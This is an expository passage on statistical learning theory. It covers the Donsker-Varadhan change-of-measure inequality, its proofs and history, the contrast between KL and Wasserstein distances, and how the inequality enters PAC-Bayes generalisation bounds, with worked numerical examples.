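# The Donsker-Varadhan change-of-measure inequality and its Wasserstein replacements in generalisation proofs

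## Guarantees on new data: the quantities involved

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a 1975 result in probability theory, bounds the average of a quantity under one probability distribution by a term computed under another, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Statistical learning theory studies when a program fitted to examples will also do well on new ones. In that field, the inequality is the standard first step in proofs of PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of guarantees that dates from the late 1990s. Since 2022, several authors have tried to replace the KL divergence with a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality no longer holds after that replacement, so each attempt needs another inequality for the first step.

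### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

A predictor h takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at its label. The loss ℓ(h, z) scores h on one example z, which is an input paired with its correct label. Unless stated otherwise in a later section, the loss lies between 0 and 1, with 0 for a perfect answer. The simplest case is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

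The sample S consists of n training examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and new examples come from that same distribution. The guarantees discussed here therefore do not apply to a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter, an example from Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

Every predictor has two averages. Its expected risk R(h) is its average loss over new examples, which nobody can compute because nobody knows the distribution. Its empirical risk R_S(h) is its average loss over the n examples in S, which anyone can compute. The generalisation gap is the difference:

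Δ_S(h) = R(h) − R_S(h)

A positive gap means that h does worse on new data than on its training data. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the empirical risk gives a numerical guarantee, for instance that the expected risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 99% (an example from Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*).

### One predictor, then finitely many

Suppose first that someone fixes h before seeing any data. The n losses of h are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how far their average can stray:

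Pr( Δ_S(h) ≥ s ) ≤ exp(−2ns²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for s turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_S(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the values used in every worked example below, the bound is 0.012.

The proof uses an exponential moment, the expectation of e raised to a random quantity, as does everything that follows. Because the examples are independent, the expectation of exp(λΔ_S(h)) splits into a product of n factors, one per example. A lemma also due to Hoeffding bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8n²), so the product is at most exp(λ²/8n). Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable is at least c with probability at most its mean divided by c) then implies that Δ_S(h) is at least s with probability at most exp(λ²/8n − λs). Setting λ = 4ns minimises this bound and gives the result.

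All of this breaks down if h depends on S, as it does whenever h is learned from S. Seldin gives the example of a university with 2n students, where the task is to predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The sample holds n students, and the candidate predictors are all possible tables from numbers to answers. Some table fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But the sample contains at most half of the students, and for the rest the table's answers are no better than guesses, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, the gap is about twenty times what Hoeffding's inequality would allow for a fixed predictor. The inequality still holds for each table taken singly, but the learner used the sample to select a table for which that sample was misleading.

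If there are only M candidates, the repair is easy. Allow each a failure probability of δ/M. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is δ; this step is the union bound. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M predictors satisfies

Δ_S(h) ≤ √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

and it no longer matters how the learner picks among them. A guarantee of this type, valid for a whole class of predictors at once, goes by the name of uniform convergence. The price of choice is only logarithmic: a thousand candidates raise the bound from 0.012 to 0.022, a million to 0.029. For the birthday tables M is 2 to the power 2n, and the bound comes out above 0.83, which is true and useless.

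A predictor with even one real-valued parameter belongs to an infinite class, so ln M is infinite. Rounding the parameters to a grid makes the class finite. Ten parameters with 100 permitted values each give 10²⁰ predictors, and the bound for those is still only 0.050. However, it covers only the predictors on the grid, and ln M grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

The budget δ need not be divided equally among the predictors. Seldin also proves a version in which predictor h receives the share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) sum to at most 1 and are fixed before seeing the data. The term ln(M/δ) becomes ln(1/(P(h)δ)), so predictors with larger weights get tighter bounds. This works for a countably infinite set of predictors but not for a continuum, because a continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero, which makes the logarithm infinite again.

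### Distributions over predictors

PAC-Bayes bounds get round this by bounding something else. In place of one predictor the learner returns a distribution Q over predictors, and draws a fresh h from Q whenever a prediction is due. The quantity to bound is the gap averaged over those draws:

Δ_S(Q) = average of Δ_S(h) over h drawn from Q

Q is the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. P, which played the role of the weights above, is the prior, a distribution that the learner fixes before seeing the data. The names come from Bayesian statistics and are slightly misleading. There the prior and a statistical model together determine the posterior, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior and any posterior, as Guedj (2026) explains in *Rethinking Generalisation*. A badly chosen P makes the bound loose but not false. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase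 that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s. "Probably" refers to the 1 − δ, and "approximately" refers to the allowance on the right-hand side.

The general shape is this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for all Q at once,

Δ_S(Q) ≤ some function of the distance from Q to P, of n and of δ

Because the bound holds for all Q at once, on a single event of probability 1 − δ, the learner may choose Q after seeing S, and may even choose the Q that minimises empirical risk plus bound. Alquier describes such bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to arbitrary parameter sets, in which a KL divergence usually replaces ln M.

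### Two ways to measure the distance from Q to P

Draw a predictor from Q and ask how many times likelier it was under Q than under P. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the answer:

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( q(h)/p(h) )

where q and p are the two densities, or the two probabilities if the class is finite. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q = P. Let P be uniform over 1,000 predictors. If Q is uniform over 100 of them, each is ten times likelier under Q, and KL(Q‖P) = ln 10, about 2.3. If Q settles on a single one, KL(Q‖P) = ln 1000, about 6.9, which is exactly the ln M of the union bound. It makes no difference which 100 predictors Q keeps, or whether they resemble one another. Only the ratios of probabilities enter.

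The density ratio of Q to P exists only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Otherwise, KL(Q‖P) is infinite by definition, however little probability Q places where P has none. For example, if P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.01, the KL divergence is infinite because about one per cent of Q lies outside P's interval.

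The Wasserstein distance puts these two intervals 0.005 apart. Its picture is a pile of earth that somebody has to reshape into another pile. A coupling of Q and P is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution Q and Y has distribution P. It amounts to a transport plan, because it specifies how much of the earth at each place goes to each other place. W1 is the average distance the earth travels under the best plan:

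W1(Q, P) = smallest possible average of ‖X − Y‖ over all couplings

Wp is found by minimising the average p-th power of the distance over all couplings of the two distributions, then taking the p-th root. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, list two commonly used facts: any coupling gives an upper bound on Wp, and W1 is never larger than W2.

To use W1 on a function of h one has to know how steep the function is. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ L‖h − h′‖ for all h and h′; think of a landscape in which no slope exceeds L. Now move earth about on a landscape with L = 1. A clod that travels a distance r changes its height by at most r, so the average height of the pile changes by at most the average distance travelled. That shows that expectations of f under Q and P differ by at most W1(Q, P). Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality,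 from 1958, adds that the limit is exact:

W1(Q, P) = largest value of |E_Q f − E_P f| over all f with Lipschitz constant 1

where E_Q and E_P are the expectations under Q and P. For a function with constant L, the difference is at most L·W1(Q, P).

An ordinary, deterministic predictor corresponds to a Dirac distribution, which puts all its mass on one point. The W1 distance between two Dirac distributions at h and h′ is ‖h − h′‖, but the KL divergence of a Dirac distribution from a continuous prior is always infinite. A bound that uses transport distances can apply to a single trained predictor with no added randomness, which Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, consider one of the main attractions of these distances.

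### The running example

A predictor is a vector h of ten real parameters. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1 in h, so shifting the parameters by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most r. As before, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The prior P is N(0, I), the standard Gaussian in ten dimensions. The posterior Q is N(w, σ²I), a narrow Gaussian centred on the trained parameters w, with ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = 0.01.

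For Gaussians of this form Alquier gives the KL divergence in closed form. With d = 10 parameters,

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2 + (d/2)(σ² + ln(1/σ²) − 1) = 0.50 + 41.05 ≈ 41.6

Almost all of this is the 41.05 that comes from the narrowness of the distribution around w, and that term grows by 23 each time σ shrinks by a factor of ten. The distance between w and the centre of the prior adds very little.

W1 has no closed form here, but it is easy to trap. For the upper end, take each point h of the prior to w + σh, that is, shrink the cloud and shift it. Panaretos and Zemel give the general formula for W2 between Gaussians, which this plan attains:

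W2(Q, P)² = ‖w‖² + d(1 − σ)² = 1 + 9.80 = 10.80

so W1(Q, P) ≤ W2(Q, P) ≈ 3.29. For the lower end, duality permits any test function with Lipschitz constant 1. The length ‖h‖ averages 3.08 under P and 1.00 under Q, so W1 is at least 2.08. That gives a rough bracket of 2.1 to 3.3. A better test function is the distance to w, which averages 3.24 under P and 0.03 under Q and lifts the lower end to 3.20. So W1(Q, P) is about 3.2 or 3.3. If σ goes to zero and Q becomes the Dirac distribution at w, W1 settles at 3.24 while the KL divergence goes to infinity.

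The values 3.2 and 41.6 cannot be compared directly, because KL divergence is a pure number that does not depend on the units of the parameters, while W1 is a length that does. Multiplying all ten parameters by ten makes W1 ten times larger and the Lipschitz constant L of the loss ten times smaller, so only the product L·W1 is meaningful. The effect of either number on a guarantee also depends on the inequality in which it appears.

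Hoeffding's bound on the exponential moment holds for each fixed h, and because the prior P does not depend on the data, it also holds on average over h drawn from P. But Δ_S(Q) is an average under Q, which the learner chose after looking at S. A change-of-measure inequality bounds an expectation under Q by a quantity computed under P plus a measure of how far Q is from P. In the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, the quantity under P is an exponential moment and the measure is KL(Q‖P). Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives another such inequality, but applied directly to the loss of the running example, it adds at least 3.2 to a quantity that cannot exceed 1, and a larger sample does not reduce the added term. The question for the Wasserstein bounds is therefore which inequality lets one pass from Q to P, how large its extra term is, and what it requires one to assume about the loss.

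## 1975 to 1983: the Donsker-Varadhan inequality and its proof

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds for any two probability distributions P and Q on the same space and any real-valued function f on that space:

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]

In learning theory the points of the space are predictors, but the inequality does not require this. Q appears on the right-hand side only through the KL divergence, so a bound on the exponential moment under P gives a bound that holds for every Q simultaneously.

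The inequality is informative only when its right-hand side is finite, which requires both the KL divergence and E_P[e^f] to be finite. A finite KL divergence implies that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The function f may be unbounded.

### Rare events and Markov processes

*Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II* (Donsker and Varadhan, 1975) began a series that continued with part III (1976) and part IV (1983). The series studies the long-run behaviour of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. The work belongs to the theory of large deviations, which estimates exponentially small probabilities. In 1980 lecture notes, excerpted on the web page *Large deviation theory*, the mathematician Mark Kac called it "the most interesting and novel development" in its field since the early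 fifties.

A small calculation from Varadhan (2008), in *Large Deviations*, shows where the KL divergence comes in. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent standard normal variables and θ a positive number. The expectation of exp(θ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is exactly exp(nθ²/2). The average of the Xᵢ is almost always close to zero, so this large value comes from rare events in which the average is near some other value a. Such an event has probability roughly exp(−na²/2), and the quantity inside the expectation is then about exp(nθa), so the event contributes about exp(n(θa − a²/2)). This contribution is largest at a = θ, where it equals exp(nθ²/2).

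Let P = N(0, 1), Q = N(a, 1) and f(x) = θx. Then E_Q[f] = θa, KL(Q‖P) = a²/2 and ln E_P[e^f] = θ²/2, so the Donsker-Varadhan inequality for this pair is θa − a²/2 ≤ θ²/2. The KL divergence measures how quickly data from P become unlikely to look like data from Q as the number of observations grows. Sanov's theorem of 1957 shows in general that the empirical distribution of n independent draws from P is close to Q with probability roughly exp(−n·KL(Q‖P)).

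Donsker and Varadhan wanted the same thing for draws that depend on one another. Take a Markov chain on finitely many states, with a positive probability π(x, y) of moving from x to y, and a function V on the states. The expectation of exp(V(X₁) + … + V(Xₙ)) grows like ρⁿ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries π(x, y)exp(V(y)). As Varadhan explains, ln ρ is the largest value, over all distributions q on the states, of the average of V under q minus H(q). Here H(q) is the exponential rate at which the probability that the chain divides its time among the states in the proportions q decays as n grows. If the next state does not depend on the current one, the chain is a sequence of independent draws from some P, the eigenvalue is E_P[exp(V)], and H(q) is KL(q‖P). Learning theorists use this special case.

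### Two proofs

Assume that KL(Q‖P) and E_P[e^f] are finite. Write dQ/dP for the density ratio of Q to P. Multiplying by dQ/dP turns an average under P into an average under Q, and dividing by it does the reverse. Hence

E_P[e^f] ≥ E_Q[ e^f / (dQ/dP) ] = E_Q[ exp(f − ln(dQ/dP)) ]

The first step is an inequality because an average under Q leaves out any points to which Q gives no probability. Jensen's inequality, which puts the average of a convex function at or above the function of the average, then gives

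E_Q[ exp(f − ln(dQ/dP)) ] ≥ exp( E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) )

Taking logarithms finishes the proof.

The other proof takes about as long and also shows how much the inequality gives away. Let P_f be P reweighted by e^f, that is, the distribution whose density relative to P is e^f / E_P[e^f]. It gives extra probability to points where f is large. Dividing densities gives

ln(dQ/dP_f) = ln(dQ/dP) − f + ln E_P[e^f]

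Averaging both sides under Q, when E_Q[f] is finite, and rearranging gives

KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f] − E_Q[f] = KL(Q‖P_f)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality follows. Its slack, the right-hand side minus the left, is KL(Q‖P_f), which is zero if and only if Q = P_f.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, states the result in this form, as an equality whose slack vanishes only at P_f. The equality is a special case of a broader identity that allows several priors, each raised to its own power. Balsubramani argues that the term an inequality drops helps explain why worst-case bounds are so much looser than what happens in practice. *Information on trajectories* (2026) extends the equality to a P whose total mass is finite but not 1, and to the case where e^f is zero on part of the space, provided Q puts no probability there.

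### Two points

Let the space have two points, with P = (0.5, 0.5), Q = (0.9, 0.1) and f = (1, 0). The left-hand side is E_Q[f] = 0.9. On the right,

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368

ln E_P[e^f] = ln((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.620

which add up to 0.988. The slack is 0.088. To check this against the identity, reweight P by e^f, which gives P_f ≈ (0.731, 0.269), and compute KL(Q‖P_f) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.731) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.269) ≈ 0.088.

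With P and f fixed, other choices of Q divide the same 0.620 differently:

| Q | E_Q[f] | KL(Q‖P) | E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖P_f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), which is P | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| (0.731, 0.269), which is P_f | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.088 |
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.620. Moving probability to the first point raises the average of f, but beyond 0.731 the KL divergence rises faster than the average.

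One can also keep Q = (0.9, 0.1) and change f to ln(dQ/dP), which is (ln 1.8, ln 0.2) ≈ (0.588, −1.609). Then E_P[e^f] = 0.5·1.8 + 0.5·0.2 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, and E_Q[f] is KL(Q‖P) by definition, so both sides are 0.368. This choice of f always gives equality, because reweighting P by dQ/dP gives Q. Adding a constant to f changes both sides by the same amount, so f = (ln 9, 0) also gives equality.

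### Two formulas, and who stated them

Because suitable choices remove the slack, the inequality turns into two exact formulas. Fix P and Q, and let f vary:

KL(Q‖P) = largest value of E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f] over all f

Fix P and f instead, and let Q vary:

ln E_P[e^f] = largest value of E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) over all Q

"Largest value" here means the supremum, the least number that no choice exceeds, since a maximum need not exist. In the first formula ln(dQ/dP) may be unbounded, or minus infinity where Q has no mass, but Varadhan notes that it is enough to search over bounded functions, or even bounded continuous ones. The formula also holds when Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P. In that case some set A has probability zero under P but not under Q. Let f equal t on A and zero elsewhere. The exponential moment stays at 1 while E_Q[f] = t·Q(A) grows without limit as t increases,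 so the supremum is infinite, which matches the definition of the KL divergence.

Any f gives a lower bound on the divergence. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies this bound to mutual information, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginals. Its proof is the reweighting argument above.

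In the second formula, P_f attains the maximum if the average of |f|e^f under P is finite, a condition from *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026). In a limiting case, e^f equals 1 on a set B and 0 outside it. The smallest KL divergence from P of any distribution confined to B is then ln(1/P(B)), and P conditioned on B attains it. If P is uniform over 1,000 predictors and B contains 100 of them, the minimum is ln 10. This is the value found earlier for the uniform distribution on B, and every other distribution on B has a larger divergence.

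Sources disagree about who should get credit for these formulas. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits the first to a lemma of Donsker and Varadhan and the second to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* credits the second to Donsker and Varadhan, and Balsubramani uses the two names for the same principle.

The case for Gibbs is strong. The physical version concerns a system whose state h has energy V(h) at temperature T. In units that make Boltzmann's constant 1, its free energy is F = −T ln E_P[e^(−V/T)]. Setting f = −V/T in the second formula and multiplying by −T gives

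F = smallest value of E_Q[V] + T·KL(Q‖P) over all Q

This is the textbook relation "free energy equals energy minus temperature times entropy", with −KL(Q‖P) as the entropy. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) derives it from Jensen's inequality in the same way. The minimising distribution is P reweighted by e^(−V/T), the Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution. Gibbs also had a simpler principle, that the entropy of an isolated system, whose energy lies in a narrow band, is largest when all states in the band are equally likely. *Gibbs variational principles and Boltzmann irreversible theorem* (2026) gives the argument. With P uniform over the band, the principle amounts to KL(Q‖P) ≥ 0, which is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality for f = 0.

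*Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes the second formula as essentially due to Gibbs, and traces rigorous versions back at least to the 1950s, in Solomon Kullback's work on information theory and Sanov's on large deviations. The inequality had therefore been proved rigorously well before 1975.

There is a third claimant. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treats KL divergence as a kind of squared distance and asks which member of a set of distributions lies closest to a given one. The paper does not state either supremum formula. What it does contain is an identity for three distributions, which in the present notation reads

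KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R) = E_Q[ln(dR/dP)]

Put R = P_f, and the right-hand side becomes E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f]. This is the equality of the second proof, so for a single prior the 2026 restatement was one substitution away in 1975. Csiszár used the identity for something else. If Q and P_f give f the same average, it implies

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_f) + KL(P_f‖P)

which has the form of Pythagoras' theorem. Among all distributions that give f that average, P_f is consequently the closest to P, a result that Csiszar credits to Kullback.

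So the formula over Q is due to Gibbs, the exact identity appears in Csiszár, and the formula over f best deserves the name Donsker-Varadhan. The inequality is common to all three.

### Scaling f

In the two-point example the inequality bounded 0.9 by 0.988. A better bound is available at no cost. Apply the inequality to λf, where λ is any positive number, and divide by λ:

E_Q[f] ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(λf)] ) / λ

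With λ = 1, the bound is 0.988, as before. With λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, it is exactly 0.9, because reweighting (0.5, 0.5) by e^(λf) and normalising gives (0.9, 0.1), which is Q. Increasing λ shrinks the KL term but increases the exponential-moment term. In physics, λ is an inverse temperature.

To choose λ without knowing the whole exponential moment, one needs a bound on it. A function f is sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ if, for every real λ,

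ln E_P[ exp(λ(f − E_P[f])) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this condition with equality, so the condition limits the tails of f to those of a Gaussian. Any f with values between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ = 1/2, by Hoeffding's lemma, which is also used to prove the bound for a single predictor. Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, assume a vector version of the condition for the noise in a system that evolves over time.

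Now apply the scaled inequality to f − E_P[f]:

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P)/λ + λσ²/2

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. They are equal at λ = √(2KL(Q‖P))/σ, which minimises the sum, and there

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ σ√(2KL(Q‖P))

Since −f satisfies the same condition, the bound also holds for the absolute value of the difference. In the two-point example, σ = 1/2 and the bound is √(0.368/2) ≈ 0.429, while the true difference is 0.4. The gap comes from replacing the actual exponential moment with its sub-Gaussian upper bound. For P = N(0, 1), Q = N(a, 1) with a > 0 and f(x) = x, the difference and the bound both equal a.

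If f is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere, the result is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between the event's probabilities under Q and P by √(KL(Q‖P)/2). Csiszár's paper uses an equivalent form and cites three independent proofs from 1967.

The bound has the same form as the Kantorovich-Rubinstein bound L·W1(Q, P), but σ depends on how the values of f are distributed under P, not on how steep f is. A function can change sharply between neighbouring points and still have a small σ.

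Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, give a recent example of the whole argument. In knowledge distillation a "student" model learns from labels that a "teacher" model has produced. Li and He take P to be the joint distribution of data and model in the teacher's training and Q the corresponding distribution for the student. If the teacher's generalisation gap is sub-Gaussian under P, the student's average gap exceeds the teacher's by at most σ√(2KL(Q‖P)). (The definition of sub-Gaussian printed in the paper lacks the logarithm, and at λ = 0 would demand 1 ≤ 0; the proof uses the correct condition.)

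They also derive a lower bound from a different assumption, that for some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1 the gap H satisfies ln E_P[e^(−ηH)] ≤ −cη·E_P[H]. Applying Donsker-Varadhan to −ηH gives

E_Q[H] ≥ c·E_P[H] − KL(Q‖P)/η

The divergence enters linearly here, so the square root in the other bound comes from the sub-Gaussian assumption and the choice of λ. Taking f to be a multiple of the generalisation gap in a PAC-Bayes proof involves the same kind of choice.

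### Why the exponential

The exponential moment is the demanding part of the inequality, and it is natural to ask whether something milder, such as a variance, could take its place. Varadhan (2010), in *Large Deviations. A survey*, traces the theory to a duality between two functions, e^x and x ln x − x. In concrete terms, for every a > 0 and every real y,

ay ≤ a ln a − a + e^y

with equality exactly when y = ln a. To see this, fix y and maximise ay − a ln a + a over a. The derivative, y − ln a, vanishes at a = e^y, and the maximum is e^y.

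This inequality between numbers contains the one between distributions. At each point put a = dQ/dP and y = f − c, with c a constant, and average under P. The average of a ln a is KL(Q‖P), and the average of a is 1, so

E_Q[f] − c ≤ KL(Q‖P) − 1 + e^(−c)·E_P[e^f]

Setting c = ln E_P[e^f] makes the last term equal to 1 and gives the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. The same step with y equal to the positive part of f shows that this part has a finite average under Q whenever KL(Q‖P) and E_P[e^f] are finite, so the left-hand side of the inequality cannot then be plus infinity. Csiszár uses a slightly weaker form, ab ≤ a ln a + e^b, to prove that the averages of f under Qₙ tend to its average under P if KL(Qₙ‖P) tends to zero and f has finite exponential moments near zero.

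The logarithm in the KL divergence thus determines that the other term in the bound is the log exponential moment, ln E_P[e^f]. A divergence built on another convex function of dQ/dP gives a bound with a different function of f. For KL, the log exponential moment is the smallest term possible. Suppose a quantity C(f), computed under P alone, satisfies E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + C(f) for every Q. Then C(f) is at least E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) for every Q, and by the second formula the supremum of those values is ln E_P[e^f].

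The lognormal distribution, the distribution of e^X for a Gaussian X, is an example of what this rules out. All its moments are finite, but the expectation of e^(λx) is infinite for every λ > 0. If P is lognormal and f(x) = x, then for every λ > 0 and every constant C, some Q violates λE_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + C. We can construct such a Q by capping λf at a high level k and reweighting P by the exponential of the capped function. As k grows, λE_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) tends to infinity. A loss between 0 and 1 avoids this problem because its exponential moments are finite under every prior.

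## 1998 to 2009: how the inequality enters PAC-Bayes proofs

In a PAC-Bayes proof, f is a function of the generalisation gap, written f_S(h) because it depends on both the sample S and the predictor h. Hoeffding's argument for a single predictor does not cover R_S(Q), because Q also depends on the sample. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to account for that dependence with a KL(Q‖P) term.

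The proof has five steps. E_S is the expectation over samples.

1. Choose a function f_S(h) that is large when h does much worse on new data than on S.
2. Apply the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For every sample S and every posterior Q, E_Q[f_S] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(f_S)].
3. Average the exponential moment over samples and swap the two expectations: E_S E_P[e^(f_S)] = E_P E_S[e^(f_S)].
4. Find a number M such that E_S[e^(f_S(h))] ≤ M for each single predictor h. The average over P is then at most M too.
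5. Apply Markov's inequality once, to the random number E_P[e^(f_S)], whose mean is at most M. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most M/δ.

Steps 2 and 5 together imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

E_Q[f_S] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ)

The swap in step 3 is valid because P is the same for every sample and e^(f_S) is never negative. It would fail with Q in place of P, because Q changes with S. After the swap, h is fixed while the sample varies, so step 4 is an ordinary calculation about independent examples. Step 5 doesn't involve a posterior, so a single event of probability 1 − δ covers every posterior. The remaining task is to turn the bound on the average of f_S into a bound on Δ_S(Q), and the method depends on f_S.

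### The linear bound and the choice of λ

The simplest choice is f_S = λΔ_S for a positive number λ. Hoeffding's lemma gives M = exp(λ²/8n), and dividing the result by λ gives

Δ_S(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), where it equals

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

In the running example, KL(Q‖P) is 41.6, the best λ is about 1,890, and the bound is 0.047, compared with 0.012 for a single predictor fixed in advance.

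The learner cannot use this λ. The function f_S must be chosen before the sample arrives, because the event in step 5 differs for each λ, but the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), and Q depends on S. For a single fixed predictor, Catoni optimises λ without penalty, since the best value depends only on R(h), which is unknown but not random.

A moderately wrong guess for λ loosens the bound only a little. If λ is off by a factor of two in either direction, the bound rises by 25%, to 0.059. If λ is ten times too small, the bound rises to 0.24.

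One can also try several values of λ and combine the resulting bounds with the union bound. For the seven values 700, 1,400, 2,800 and so on up to 44,800, each bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/7. All seven then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner may report the smallest, which in the running example is 0.051, at λ = 1,400. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this grid is fine enough for any Q, because whenever the best possible bound is below 1, the best λ is within a factor of √2 of a grid value. The loss from that mismatch is at most 6%, in addition to the extra ln 7 in the numerator.

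The linear bound improves on the union bound when many predictors fit the data about equally well. Let P be uniform over a million predictors. If the posterior Q puts all its mass on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is 13.8, and with a well-chosen λ the bound is 0.029, the same as the union bound. If 10,000 predictors fit equally well and Q is uniform over those, KL(Q‖P) falls to 4.6 and the bound falls to 0.019.

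### The Gibbs posterior

Once λ is fixed, the learner can ask which Q makes the guarantee on R(Q) as small as possible. The terms that involve Q are R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The variational formula for ln E_P[e^f], with f = −λR_S, gives their smallest value,

−(1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λR_S)]

and it also identifies the only distribution that attains it, which is P reweighted by e^(−λR_S). This is the Gibbs posterior, the Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution with the empirical risk as energy and 1/λ as temperature. With a small λ the Gibbs posterior stays near the prior, and with a large one it concentrates on predictors that do well on the sample.

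If the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, then e^(−λR_S) is the likelihood of the whole sample raised to the power λ/n. Setting λ = n gives Bayes' rule. Other values give a tempered posterior, a modification that *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) credits to a 2006 paper by Zhang. (Such losses need not lie between 0 and 1, so the bound above does not cover them without further work.)

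Catoni considers the Gibbs posterior computable in practice because Bayesian statisticians have long experience with Monte Carlo sampling. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, object that nobody knows how long the sampler must run, so there is no real control over its precision. They instead restrict Q to Gaussians of unit variance. If P is centred at w_p and Q at w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w_p‖²/2, and for linear classifiers the objective has a closed form. With w_p = 0, it is the support vector machine objective with a non-convex loss in place of the usual convex one.

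In the running example, widening the posterior from σ = 0.01 to the prior's σ = 1 would reduce the KL divergence to 0.5 and the bound on the gap to 0.013. But its draws would lie at an average distance of about 3 from the trained parameters, so the empirical risk, which is added to the gap bound to give the guarantee, could be much worse.

### McAllester's proofs and the squared gap

Alquier traces the first PAC-Bayes bounds to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and a 1998 paper by David McAllester. McAllester's first results did not treat arbitrary posteriors. One was the weighted union bound for countably many predictors, which needs no change of measure. Another covered posteriors obtained by restricting the prior to a set U and renormalising, for which KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(U)). The journal version, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), allows any prior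 on any space of predictors, including continuous ones.

The theorem for all posteriors appeared at a conference in 1999, and its proof did not use the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. McAllester (2003) describes that proof in an endnote to *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*. The 1999 proof already contained steps 3 to 5, which give an upper bound on the average under P of an exponential in Δ_S². It then used a custom optimisation to find the largest possible average of |Δ_S| under Q given this bound. This maximum was roughly the average under Q of √(ln(q/p)/2n), where q/p is the density ratio. Jensen's inequality moved the average inside the square root, which produced the KL divergence.

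Robert Schapire suggested maximising the average of Δ_S² instead. A lemma in the 2003 paper gives a simple solution to this problem. The lemma is the scaled form of the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, with an upper bound on the exponential moment in place of the moment itself. McAllester proves it for finitely many points with Lagrange multipliers, extends it by a limiting argument, and cites neither Donsker nor Varadhan.

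In terms of the template, McAllester's choice is f_S = (2n − 1)Δ_S². For step 4, Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form puts the probability of |Δ_S(h)| ≥ x at no more than 2exp(−2nx²). Integrating against this tail gives

E_S[exp((2n − 1)Δ_S(h)²)] ≤ 1 + ∫ 2(2n − 1)x · exp((2n − 1)x²) · 2exp(−2nx²) dx = 4n − 1

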